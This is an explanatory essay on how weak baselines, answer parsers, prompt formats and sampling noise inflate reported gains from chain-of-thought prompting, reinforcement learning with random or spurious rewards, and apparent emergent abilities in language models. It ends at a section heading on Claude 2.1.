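Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation that solves the problem. The dots gave it extra tokens to compute with, but the score stayed close to the baseline. Wei and colleagues conclude that extra computation alone does not explain the gain. The serial argument predicts the same result, because dots add parallel work but carry no intermediate result back to the model's first layer, so they don't lengthen the sequence of steps.

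They also prompted the model to write only an equation before the answer. This helped on problems with one or two steps but did little on GSM8K, where turning the words into an equation is hard. In one problem, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first half of the game and 25% more in the second. LaMDA, limited to an equation, wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. When it could use sentences, it calculated 5 points for the second half and gave the correct total of 9.

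The written steps were usually sound when the answer was right. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K solutions and found that only two reached the answer by coincidence.

### The gain is concentrated in math and symbolic tasks

If written steps help by carrying intermediate results, they should help most on tasks that require calculation. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* with 1,218 published comparisons from 110 papers. Step-by-step prompts beat direct answers by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words), 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average scores were 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

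Even that last 0.7 points may not come from reasoning. Sprague and colleagues note that the direct baseline used less computation, and suggest letting it combine answers from several prompts. A vote over direct answers could plausibly close such a small gap. Voting would be a weaker substitute for chain-of-thought on math, because extra answers do not make the sequence of steps in any one answer longer.

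The published comparisons came from many authors with prompts of varying quality, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Their baseline prompt told the model to answer immediately, and they checked that the answer came early in the reply. They adapted the parser to each model and dataset to limit unreadable replies. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but by little or nothing on tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

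Answer format is unlikely to be part of the reason for this pattern, although math tests often ask for a number and the other tests for a letter. All MMLU questions are multiple-choice, yet up to 95% of the total gain on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply. There is no obvious reason why errors in reading the answer letters would be concentrated in those questions.

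Sprague and colleagues then split the solving of math and logic problems into two steps, writing a formal plan and carrying it out. Models that worked through the plan in writing did better than models that answered directly from it, and an external program that carried out the plan did better still. Most of the benefit therefore came from carrying out the steps, as the serial argument predicts. But chain-of-thought prompting is not always the best use of extra computation, because a model with access to code can hand the calculation to a program.

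### Gains that came from the answer format

Some large differences in Kojima and colleagues' results have much less to do with reasoning. They ran the baseline with two answer prompts. One specified the expected format, such as "The answer (Yes or No) is", and the other was just "The answer is". The reported gains use the prompt that specifies the format. The last column below gives the recovered share with the plain prompt instead.

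| Test | Baseline, format named (%) | Baseline, plain (%) | Step by step (%) | Recovered share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 12.5 | 40.7 | 7 |
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 22.7 | 78.7 | 8 |
| Coin Flip | 12.8 | 53.8 | 91.4 | 52 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 | 54.3 | 54.8 | 99 |

Coin Flip and StrategyQA have yes/no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near 13% suggests the parser often found neither "yes" nor "no" in the reply. On StrategyQA, the 42-point difference is spurious in the sense used here, because deleting "(Yes or No)" from the baseline's prompt recovers nearly all of it. Kojima and colleagues do not present this difference as a success, and they say the method brought no gain on commonsense tests. On Coin Flip, about 38 points of the difference remain after the same change. The arithmetic gains hardly change.

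Parsing can also exaggerate the value of worked examples. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave three models between 1 and 16 worked examples from GSM8K's training set. The examples end with four hash signs and the answer, and the researchers first scored the replies with a strict rule that searched for that pattern. They then rescored the same solutions by asking the model to return only its final number. The last column shows the score when the prompt contained only the question.

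| Model | 1 example, strict rule (%) | 1 example, repaired (%) | 16 examples, strict rule (%) | 16 examples, repaired (%) | Question only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 60.8 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0 | 86.9 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 78.0 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 67.3 |

Going from 1 example to 16 appears to raise Qwen's score by 78 points under the strict rule, but the score falls by 2.4 points with the repaired extraction. After a single example, Qwen rarely used the hash signs, so the strict rule could extract an answer from only 3.5% of its replies. Qwen's accuracy on those replies was about 86%, close to its score with the repaired extraction.

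With parsing repaired, whether worked examples help depends on the model. They raised Llama's score by about 12 points over the bare question but lowered Mathstral's by more than 11. Mathstral is trained for math and writes out its steps without being asked. When the examples were its own correct solutions to training problems, it scored 83.6%, about the same as with no examples, so the human-written style seems to have caused the drop. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that copying a style unlike its own distracts the model from the problem.

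The paper's text overstates the gap between the bare question and worked examples for Qwen. It gives 83.4% as the best score with worked examples, but the paper's results include 87.6% with four examples, 1 point below the score for the bare question. Pushkin and colleagues point out that *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also finds prompts without examples more effective for recent models on math. The evidence that examples hurt performance is strong for Mathstral and weak for Qwen.

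Mathstral's developers reported 77.1% on GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt. A new method that only removed those examples would appear to gain almost 7 points over that figure.

### The gain in newer models

Several later studies have measured how much newer models gain from being asked for steps. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared three prompts on GSM8K with successive OpenAI models. The next table combines these results with those of Pushkin and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues. The last column gives the share of the baseline's wrong answers that the prompt removed, net of any new mistakes.

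| Model | Baseline prompt | Baseline (%) | Step by step (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Answer at once | 10.4 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 34 |
| PaLM 540B | Answer at once | 12.5 | 43.0 | 30.5 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Question only | 67.3 | 81.4 | 14.1 | 43 |
| Mathstral 7B | Question only | 83.8 | 86.1 | 2.3 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Question only | 88.6 | 90.9 | 2.3 | 20 |
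| GPT-4o, 100 questions | Question only | 88.0 | 93.0 | 5.0 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | Question only | 94.0 | 96.4 | 2.4 | 39 |

In most of the newer models, the gain falls from about 30 points to between 2 and 5. Part of the fall is a ceiling effect, because a model that already scores 94% can gain at most 6 points. Chain-of-thought prompting removes at least as large a share of errors in GPT-5 as it did in the original result.

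The GPT-5 figure comes from one run of each prompt on 1,317 questions, in which asking for steps produced 31 more correct answers. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even in the case least favorable to the method, where no question was wrong under both prompts, McNemar's test gives $\chi^2 = 30^2/127 = 7.1$ and $p$ of about 0.008. However, parsing could explain some of the difference. When a reply had no marked answer, the parser took its last number. In Khan's example, it would read a reply ending "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. Only the step-by-step prompt told the model to state its final answer clearly at the end. The model's identity is also uncertain, because its version label is dated October 2024, well before GPT-5's release.

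Khan's "prompting inversion" involves a different prompt, which told the model not to use common sense and to stick strictly to the numbers given. It scored 4 points higher than a plain request for steps on GPT-4o, or four questions out of 100, and 2.4 points lower on GPT-5. These results are weak evidence of a reversal and no evidence that a plain request for steps has become harmful.

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models from three families on programming tasks. Each model wrote 195 Python functions three times, with and without an instruction to explain its answer step by step. The percentages below are shares of functions that passed their tests.

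| Model | Without the instruction (%) | With the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4o | 42.4 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7 | 38.1 |
| Mistral Large | 40.7 | 39.1 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the effects of prompting techniques change differently from older to newer models in different model families. However, the chain-of-thought instruction brought no gain in GPT-3.5 or Qwen2, so there was no gain that could shrink in their successors. Mistral 7B gained 3.4 points, but Mistral Large has about 123 billion parameters, so the difference between the two models may reflect size more than age.

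A separate Wharton School report also describes a decline in the value of chain-of-thought prompting. This fits Ku's finding that detailed instructions did not significantly change reasoning models' overall accuracy.

### A smaller gain can mean a better default

The original gain may have been real despite the later decline, because a gain also shrinks when the baseline rises. Developers now train models on worked solutions, and according to Sprague and colleagues, systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 write out steps by default when given a reasoning problem. Their baseline answers therefore already include the steps that a chain-of-thought prompt is meant to elicit.

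Models from 2024 still benefit from writing steps, although most of the benefit of asking for them has gone. The GSM8K comparison hides this because its baseline changed. The 2022 models had to answer immediately, while the newer ones could write steps under both prompts. When Sprague and colleagues forced models from 2024 to answer immediately, the gain from writing steps on GSM8K was still as large as 66.9 points.

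A tester can separate the effect of writing steps from the effect of asking for them by running three prompts: one that requires an immediate answer, one that contains only the question, and one that asks for steps. Mathstral scored 83.8% with only the question and 86.1% when asked for steps. If it scored a hypothetical 20% when it had to answer immediately, writing steps would add 66.1 points, and the question-only prompt would already produce 63.8 of them, or 97%. If it instead scored about 84% when answering immediately, it would not need written steps for these questions.

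A new prompting method for math should be compared with a baseline prompt that lets the model write out its steps, because almost any prompt that allows steps will look like a large improvement over one that requires an immediate answer. Models with internal reasoning may work through the problem before they write a visible reply, even when told to give only the answer. To test such a model without steps, the tester also has to turn its reasoning off or set it to the minimum.

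## Training gains measured against badly prompted models

A weak baseline can inflate the measured gain from training as easily as the gain from prompting, because the score before training also depends on the prompt, the sampling settings and the parser. The best-studied cases involve reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this method, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers against a key, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. A solution gets no reward if the program cannot read its answer, so the model also learns to finish its replies and put the answer where the program can find it. This can raise the model's score even if it solves no new problems.

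### A 21-point gain from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much the gain depends on correct rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized for math, with several reward rules and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain after training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The answer matches the key | 29.1 |
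| Majority vote | The answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| One example | A correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answer | The answer matches a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Chance, with a probability of 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | The reply contains a boxed answer, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about math, yet they produced 74% of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. In the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, random and incorrect rewards mostly brought no gain or lowered the score. The effect was also smaller on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME, a US math competition, random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model, rewards not based on the answer key changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

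### The explanation from habits learned earlier

Shao and colleagues argue that the training strengthened habits the model already had. Their main example is "code reasoning", in which the model writes Python code in its solution and predicts the output without running it. Before training, 65% of the replies did this, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, the share of replies containing code rose to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of reply had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score by about 10 points, half of the observed gain.

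A prompt can produce the same shift. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every reply with "Let's solve this using Python.", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. That opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, which fits the finding that random rewards did not help that model.

This leaves the question of how a random reward can strengthen anything. The training algorithm, GRPO, gives solution $i$ in a group a weight

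$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. A positive weight makes the tokens of the solution more likely, and a negative weight makes them less likely. With random rewards, the weights average zero, so the pushes should cancel out.

GRPO also has a clipping rule that stops changing a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its previous value, for example by 20%. The rule never limits the rise of a token with a probability of 0.9, because a 20% increase would take it above 1, but it does stop the token's fall at 0.72. It stops a rare token with a probability of 0.01 in both directions, at 0.012 and 0.008. Over many random updates, this favors whatever the model was already likely to write.

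Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping explains the gains from random rewards by removing its effect in three ways. The average gain disappeared, although individual runs varied widely. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that two training algorithms without the clipping bias left the same model's performance flat under random rewards. GRPO raised performance with one random seed (the number that determines a run's random choices) and lowered it with another.

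### Auditing the starting score

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. The set included one paper on training with a single example, three on rewarding a model for its own confidence, and *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the scores with Qwen's official figures and with a standardized retest in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which Prabhu co-wrote.

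Most of the papers reported baselines far below these figures. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model under a better evaluation. Chandak and colleagues suggest that changes to the prompt format, parser, temperature, output limit and number of demonstrations could produce much of the reported improvement without training. They acknowledge that some of Qwen's official scores used demonstrations while the papers did not, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt with demonstrations.

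In the retest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500 without demonstrations, nearly 15 points above the 49.4% reported in *Spurious Rewards*. The next table uses 64.3% as the matched baseline.

| Reward | Score after training (%) | Gain left over 64.3% (points) | Recovered share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5 | 14.2 | 51 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | 12.2 | 55 |
| One example | 75.4 | 11.1 | 57 |
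| Incorrect answer | 73.5 | 9.2 | 62 |
| Random | 70.8 | 6.5 | 70 |
| Format | 63.2 | −1.1 | 108 |

The gain from rewarding format alone is spurious in the sense used here. Measured against the higher baseline, about 6 of the 21 points gained from random rewards remain, as does about half of the gain from correct answers. Correct answers now bring more than twice the gain of random rewards, though the two looked similar in the original figures. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, makes the same rough subtraction and also finds that part of the gain remains.

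### Would a better harness raise both scores?

This subtraction takes the score before training from one evaluation setup and the score after training from another. One objection to the audit is that the better setup might raise both scores by the same 15 points, in which case the full 21.4-point gain would remain.

The deciding test is to run the untrained model and the model trained with random rewards in the same harness, using the best prompt and sampling settings for each, and to average several runs. If the trained model scores about 71%, roughly 6 points of the gain remain, and if it scores about 86%, the whole gain is real.

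Results for similar models suggest that the true figure is much closer to 71%. In the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, three other versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. The version that Shao and colleagues trained on correct answers scored 78.5% in their own setup. Adding 15 points would raise that score to about 93%, far above the 82.9% that Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored in the retest. The better setup therefore seems to help mainly the untrained model.

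Shao and colleagues responded with new experiments in an appendix and in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. They first tested the untrained model with five prompts. The last column compares each improvement over the default prompt with the 21.4-point gain from random rewards.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Readable replies (%) | Share of the random-reward gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 | 0 |
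| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 | 30 |
| Prompt from the retest | 61.6 | 93.1 | 57 |
| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project | 63.2 | 85.4 | 64 |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 | 91 |

Two ordinary prompts brought the model close to the retest's 64.3%, which supports the audit's baseline. "Lorem ipsum", the placeholder text designers use to fill a page, did even better. Shao and colleagues note that other random text does not always help, so the 91% is partly due to a lucky choice.

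Unreadable replies explain only part of the default prompt's low score. If they had been right as often as the readable ones, the score would have been 62.6%. But the prompt "Math Problem:" produced fewer readable replies than the default and still scored 6 points higher.

The team then repeated the training with each prompt. With the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts, the trained models ended at similar scores. The team describes its findings as robust across prompts, which is true of the final scores. But the gains differ, because the model starts almost 14 points higher with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt than with the default. If the randomly rewarded model again ends near 70.8%, its gain with that prompt is less than 8 points. These experiments don't quite settle the question, because they used the team's own harness, but they support the same conclusion as the audit.

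In the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues keep the original figures but add that large gains from random rewards may "not reflect genuine capability improvements". Their summary for the ICML conference recommends training with spurious rewards as a control. A new reward should therefore beat both random rewards and a well-prompted untrained model.

### Seeds, sampling settings and hardware

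Even a well-prompted baseline can give a misleading comparison if the test is small. The AIME has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME and two other math tests, changing one part of the setup at a time.

| What changed | Largest reported difference (points) |
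|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 |
| Computer cluster | 8 |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 |

Top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. The clusters had different graphics processors and memory configurations. Small differences in calculation can change one token, and the rest of a long solution may then change too.

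Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the variation between seeds as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. On the AIME, 15 points is too large to be a standard deviation. If the model's answers to the 30 questions vary independently between runs, the standard deviation of the score is at most $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points. The 15 points are more likely the gap between the best and worst runs. A gap that large still makes a single run almost useless for judging a 5-point gain.

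Some of the hardware effect may also be sampling noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five identical clusters' ten-run averages would typically differ by about 4 points. The largest observed difference was 8 points, so hardware probably matters, but its effect is probably smaller than the differences in the table.

Instruction-tuned models scored highest with a math instruction inside their chat template and lowest with no template, while base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one. A short output limit also lowered scores by cutting off long solutions before they reached an answer.

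Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests, a high enough output limit, a parser that recognizes equivalent expressions, and a prompt and sampling settings suited to each model.

### Retesting the trained models

They followed most of these recommendations in their own retest, with ten runs on the AIME and three on MATH-500. The table shows average accuracy for some of the models, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The 1.5B models come from DeepSeek-R1 Distill, which had already been trained on solutions from a much larger reasoning model.

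| Model | Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 1.5B | Starting model | 28.7 (4.8) | 22.3 (5.2) | 84.9 (0.3) |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement | 28.9 (6.0) | 21.3 (4.2) | 85.1 (0.8) |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement | 34.7 (5.5) | 24.0 (6.4) | 86.6 (1.9) |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement | 37.0 (6.6) | 30.3 (4.3) | 87.8 (1.0) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Starting model | 20.7 (3.8) | 8.7 (3.9) | 64.3 (0.5) |
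| LIMR | Reinforcement | 30.7 (3.2) | 7.8 (3.3) | 76.5 (0.4) |
| Oat-Zero | Reinforcement | 28.0 (3.1) | 8.8 (2.5) | 79.4 (0.3) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B Instruct | Qwen's own tuning | 15.7 (3.9) | 10.7 (3.8) | 82.9 (0.1) |

The developers of Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the retest, Open-RS1 was level with its starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that most reinforcement learning on the distilled models brought no significant improvement, with the exception of DeepScaleR, which gained about 8 points on each of the two AIME tests.

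STILL-3's 6-point lead on the 2024 AIME is about as large as the standard deviation of a single run, but the average of ten runs is roughly three times as precise. The lead is 2.6 standard errors, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. On the 2025 test, the lead shrinks to 1.7 points, well within the error. The training may have helped with the 30 problems on the 2024 test without improving the model's math in general.

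The gains were clearer when training began from a base model. LIMR and Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 12 and 15 points, far more than the variation between runs. They also raised its score on the 2024 AIME by 10 and 7 points but produced no gain on the 2025 test, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Qwen's own instruction-tuned model, which anyone could already download, still scored higher than both on MATH-500.

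Gains from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written solutions, held up better. OpenThinker, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, scored 88.3% on MATH-500, up from 77.1% for the original model, and 26.0% on the 2025 AIME, up from 7.3%. These gains are far outside the noise, but they partly reflect ability transferred from a larger model and do not show that the smaller model could already have solved the same problems.

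### When correct rewards matter

Later studies examined whether random rewards help only when a model has already seen the test. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found signs that Qwen2.5-7B had seen the MATH-500 benchmark. Given the first 60% of a problem, the model completed the rest word for word 21.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes the gains from spurious rewards to memorized answers.

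Wu and colleagues instead propose that random rewards work when the model is already good at the task, whether or not it has seen the questions. They trained the two models on math or logic puzzles and tested them on several benchmarks. SynLogic contains 35 types of puzzle, and Operation asks the model to apply newly defined mathematical operations. Neither model could complete any Operation questions from memory.

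| Model and test | Before (%) | Correct rewards (%) | Random rewards (%) | Format rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

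Random rewards helped both models on Operation, so contamination is not the only possible cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) also argues that spurious rewards can help without contamination.

However, the first row has the same problem as *Spurious Rewards*. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 64.6% on MATH-500, almost 24 points above Wu and colleagues' baseline. Measured against that higher score, random rewards lower accuracy by 7 points, and correct rewards raise it by only 6 points instead of 30. Prompting may also partly explain Qwen's low starting score on Operation. Testing the untrained model with several prompts would show whether its 26-point gain from random rewards holds against its best score.

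SynLogic provides the best evidence that correct rewards taught the models something. Both models started near zero, and correct rewards added 41 points for Qwen and 20 for Llama. Format rewards left their scores unchanged, which suggests that parsing failures didn't cause the low starting scores. The models had trained on easier SynLogic puzzles, so the results show learning on that family of problems rather than a general improvement in reasoning.

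### Matching the number of attempts

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reran several trained models under matched conditions. STILL-3 scored about 31.5% on the 2024 AIME, 7.9 points below the 39.3% its developers had reported. Polaris-7B's score dropped by 6.1 points. Tu and colleagues treat these drops as evidence that scores are sensitive to how models are evaluated, because the original reports used different sampling settings and ways of averaging.

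They also warn that training can make a model answer more questions without making it more accurate. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 without a readable answer, while a version trained by reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions both answered, the trained version scored 10.0% and the original 12.5%. Ordinary accuracy would still count every lucky guess among the trained version's extra answers. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, answered more questions than DeepSeek-V3 and also scored higher on the questions both answered, 34.6% against 27.5%.

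The measured gain also depends on how many attempts each model gets. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ replies is right. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR led its starting model on the 2024 AIME by 9.0 points at pass@1, but by only 0.2 points at pass@10. On the 2025 test, the lead fell from 4.4 points to 2.2. Much of the gain came from more reliably solving problems that the starting model could sometimes solve. This is useful, because a user with ten different answers does not know which one is right, but it is weaker evidence of a new ability. Tu and colleagues cite other work in which longer training produced solutions that researchers could not obtain by sampling the starting model, so some reinforcement learning may do more than improve reliability.

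The best-supported training gains come from supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, from DeepScaleR, and from correct rewards on tasks such as SynLogic where format rewards do nothing. Reinforcement learning with correct answers also improves Qwen's base models on MATH-500, but by about 12 to 15 points in the standardized retest rather than nearly 30. The 6-point gain from random rewards that remains after the audit is uncertain until someone scores both sets of weights in the same harness. Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to the amounts of training typical of open-source projects.

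## What weak baselines change in the picture of sudden gains

Weak baselines can cause both kinds of sudden gain reported in language models. In the first, a larger model scores far higher than a smaller one, which suggests that size brought a new ability. A test format that small models cannot handle can produce this jump by keeping their scores near chance, whatever they know. In the second, a single model's score jumps with no change to its weights, because someone found a better prompt or harness. This can happen when a careless setup kept the earlier score low.

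### How a test format makes scores leap with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it. MMLU seems to fit this definition, because models score about 25%, the result of guessing, up to a certain amount of training and then improve quickly.

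The lettered layout can produce this curve even if knowledge grows steadily. To answer the question about Earth's core, a model has to know that the core is iron, connect "iron" with the letter printed beside it, and output that letter. A small model that cannot use the letters falls back on a favorite one and scores about 25% however much it knows. Let $k$ be the percentage of questions that a model would get right if the layout gave it no trouble, and $s$ the share of questions on which it can use the letters. Then

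$$\text{lettered score} = 25 + s\,(k - 25).$$

With invented numbers, four models of increasing size might look like this:

| Model | Knowledge, $k$ (%) | Can use the letters, $s$ | Lettered score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 35 | 0 | 25.0 |
| Small | 42 | 0.1 | 26.7 |
| Large | 49 | 0.9 | 46.6 |
| Largest | 56 | 1 | 56.0 |

Knowledge rises by 7 points at every step, but the lettered score jumps by 20 points between the second model and the third.

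Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, looked for this effect in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They estimated each model's training computation $C$ as six times its parameters times its training tokens. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. They then described accuracy as

$$\text{accuracy} = r + \alpha \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{C}{c_e}\right),$$

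where $r$ is the score from guessing and $c_e$, the point of emergence, is the amount of computation at which scores begin to rise. Next they gave the models from before November 2023 some practice on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and fitted the formula again. The last column below shows how well a plain straight line, with no flat stretch at the start, describes accuracy against the logarithm of computation. A perfect fit would be 1.

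| Practice questions | Point of emergence on MMLU (FLOPs) | Fit of a straight line ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | $5.6 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.95 |

Practice lowered the point of emergence by a factor of 23, from about the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M, both open research models. OLMo-7B's score with lettered answers rose above chance only after 400 billion training tokens, or $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs by the same estimate. That is close to the point of emergence without practice.

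The practice questions could have taught the models facts as well as the layout. Cloze scoring helps separate these explanations because it needs no extra training. On lettered MMLU, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points at equal training computation. In cloze form, the lead was 0.8 points and not statistically significant. The newer models also had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, in their usual cloze form, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the questions were rewritten with lettered options. At equal training computation, the newer models were better at lettered questions, but the cloze results don't clearly show that they had more knowledge.

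The argument is weaker for GSM8K. Newer models led by 19 points there, and the lead disappeared after every model was fine-tuned on about 600,000 solved math problems. Fine-tuning on that many problems may well teach some math, and no cloze result rules this out. The result therefore doesn't show that the small models could solve the problems all along.

Even for simple facts, knowledge and format are hard to separate completely. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts, such as the capitals of countries, through the training of OLMo-3-7B. They asked for each fact in six formats, including completion, open questions and multiple choice. If a model stores a fact in one place and can give it in one format, it should also be able to give it in any other format it handles. In 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-format combinations that could test this,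 the model could not give the fact by the expected point in training.

Part of that figure may come from a low threshold, since Elhelo and colleagues counted a model as able to handle a format once it reliably gave a quarter of the facts in that format. But the dependence on particular pairs of fact and format grew during training and explained 23% of the variance in the finished model. A model that completes a sentence correctly but fails the multiple-choice version may therefore lack something specific to that fact in that format. Practice at answering with letters could create this missing connection as well as reveal one the model already had.

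### Scores that leap because of the metric

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed sudden gains to the way testers count correct answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument, all-or-nothing measures such as exact match show sharp jumps where the underlying token probabilities change smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Exact match requires all ten, so the expected score is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the score goes from 0.6% to 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. The score barely moves at first and then climbs steeply, although $p$ grows by the same amount each time.

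This calculation does not apply to MMLU, because a lettered answer is only one token. For such tests, Schaeffer and colleagues suggested the Brier score, which gives partial credit by measuring how far the model's probabilities for the options are from the right answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this score and still found the jump on MMLU. Switching to cloze prompts gave smoother curves, even with accuracy as the metric. The choice of metric can create a jump, but the prompt format better explains the one on MMLU.

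### Some abilities do appear abruptly

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found jumps that appear even with a smooth metric. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained ten times from different random starting weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by giving 9 after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Later checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of training.

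The jump coincided with a change in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each token draws on each earlier token. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some attended to the previous token and others to the place to copy from. Baherwani and colleagues imposed the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint on the earlier one, which recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence that the attention patterns were the bottleneck. A user cannot make this change, so for practical purposes the earlier checkpoint did not have the ability.

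Chance partly determined when a model learned the repetition task. Some small models never learned it, while all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that smooth metrics remove some jumps but leave others, including cases where some models succeed and others fail even though they differ only in their random starting point.

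A model's average performance can rise steadily even if it learns each skill suddenly, as long as it learns thousands of small skills at different times. A benchmark that depends on one such skill would show a real jump. It is unclear how far this extends, because the experiments cover elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters. They don't show that a model learns an ability such as writing working software in one step.

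### Claude 2.1 and one added sentence

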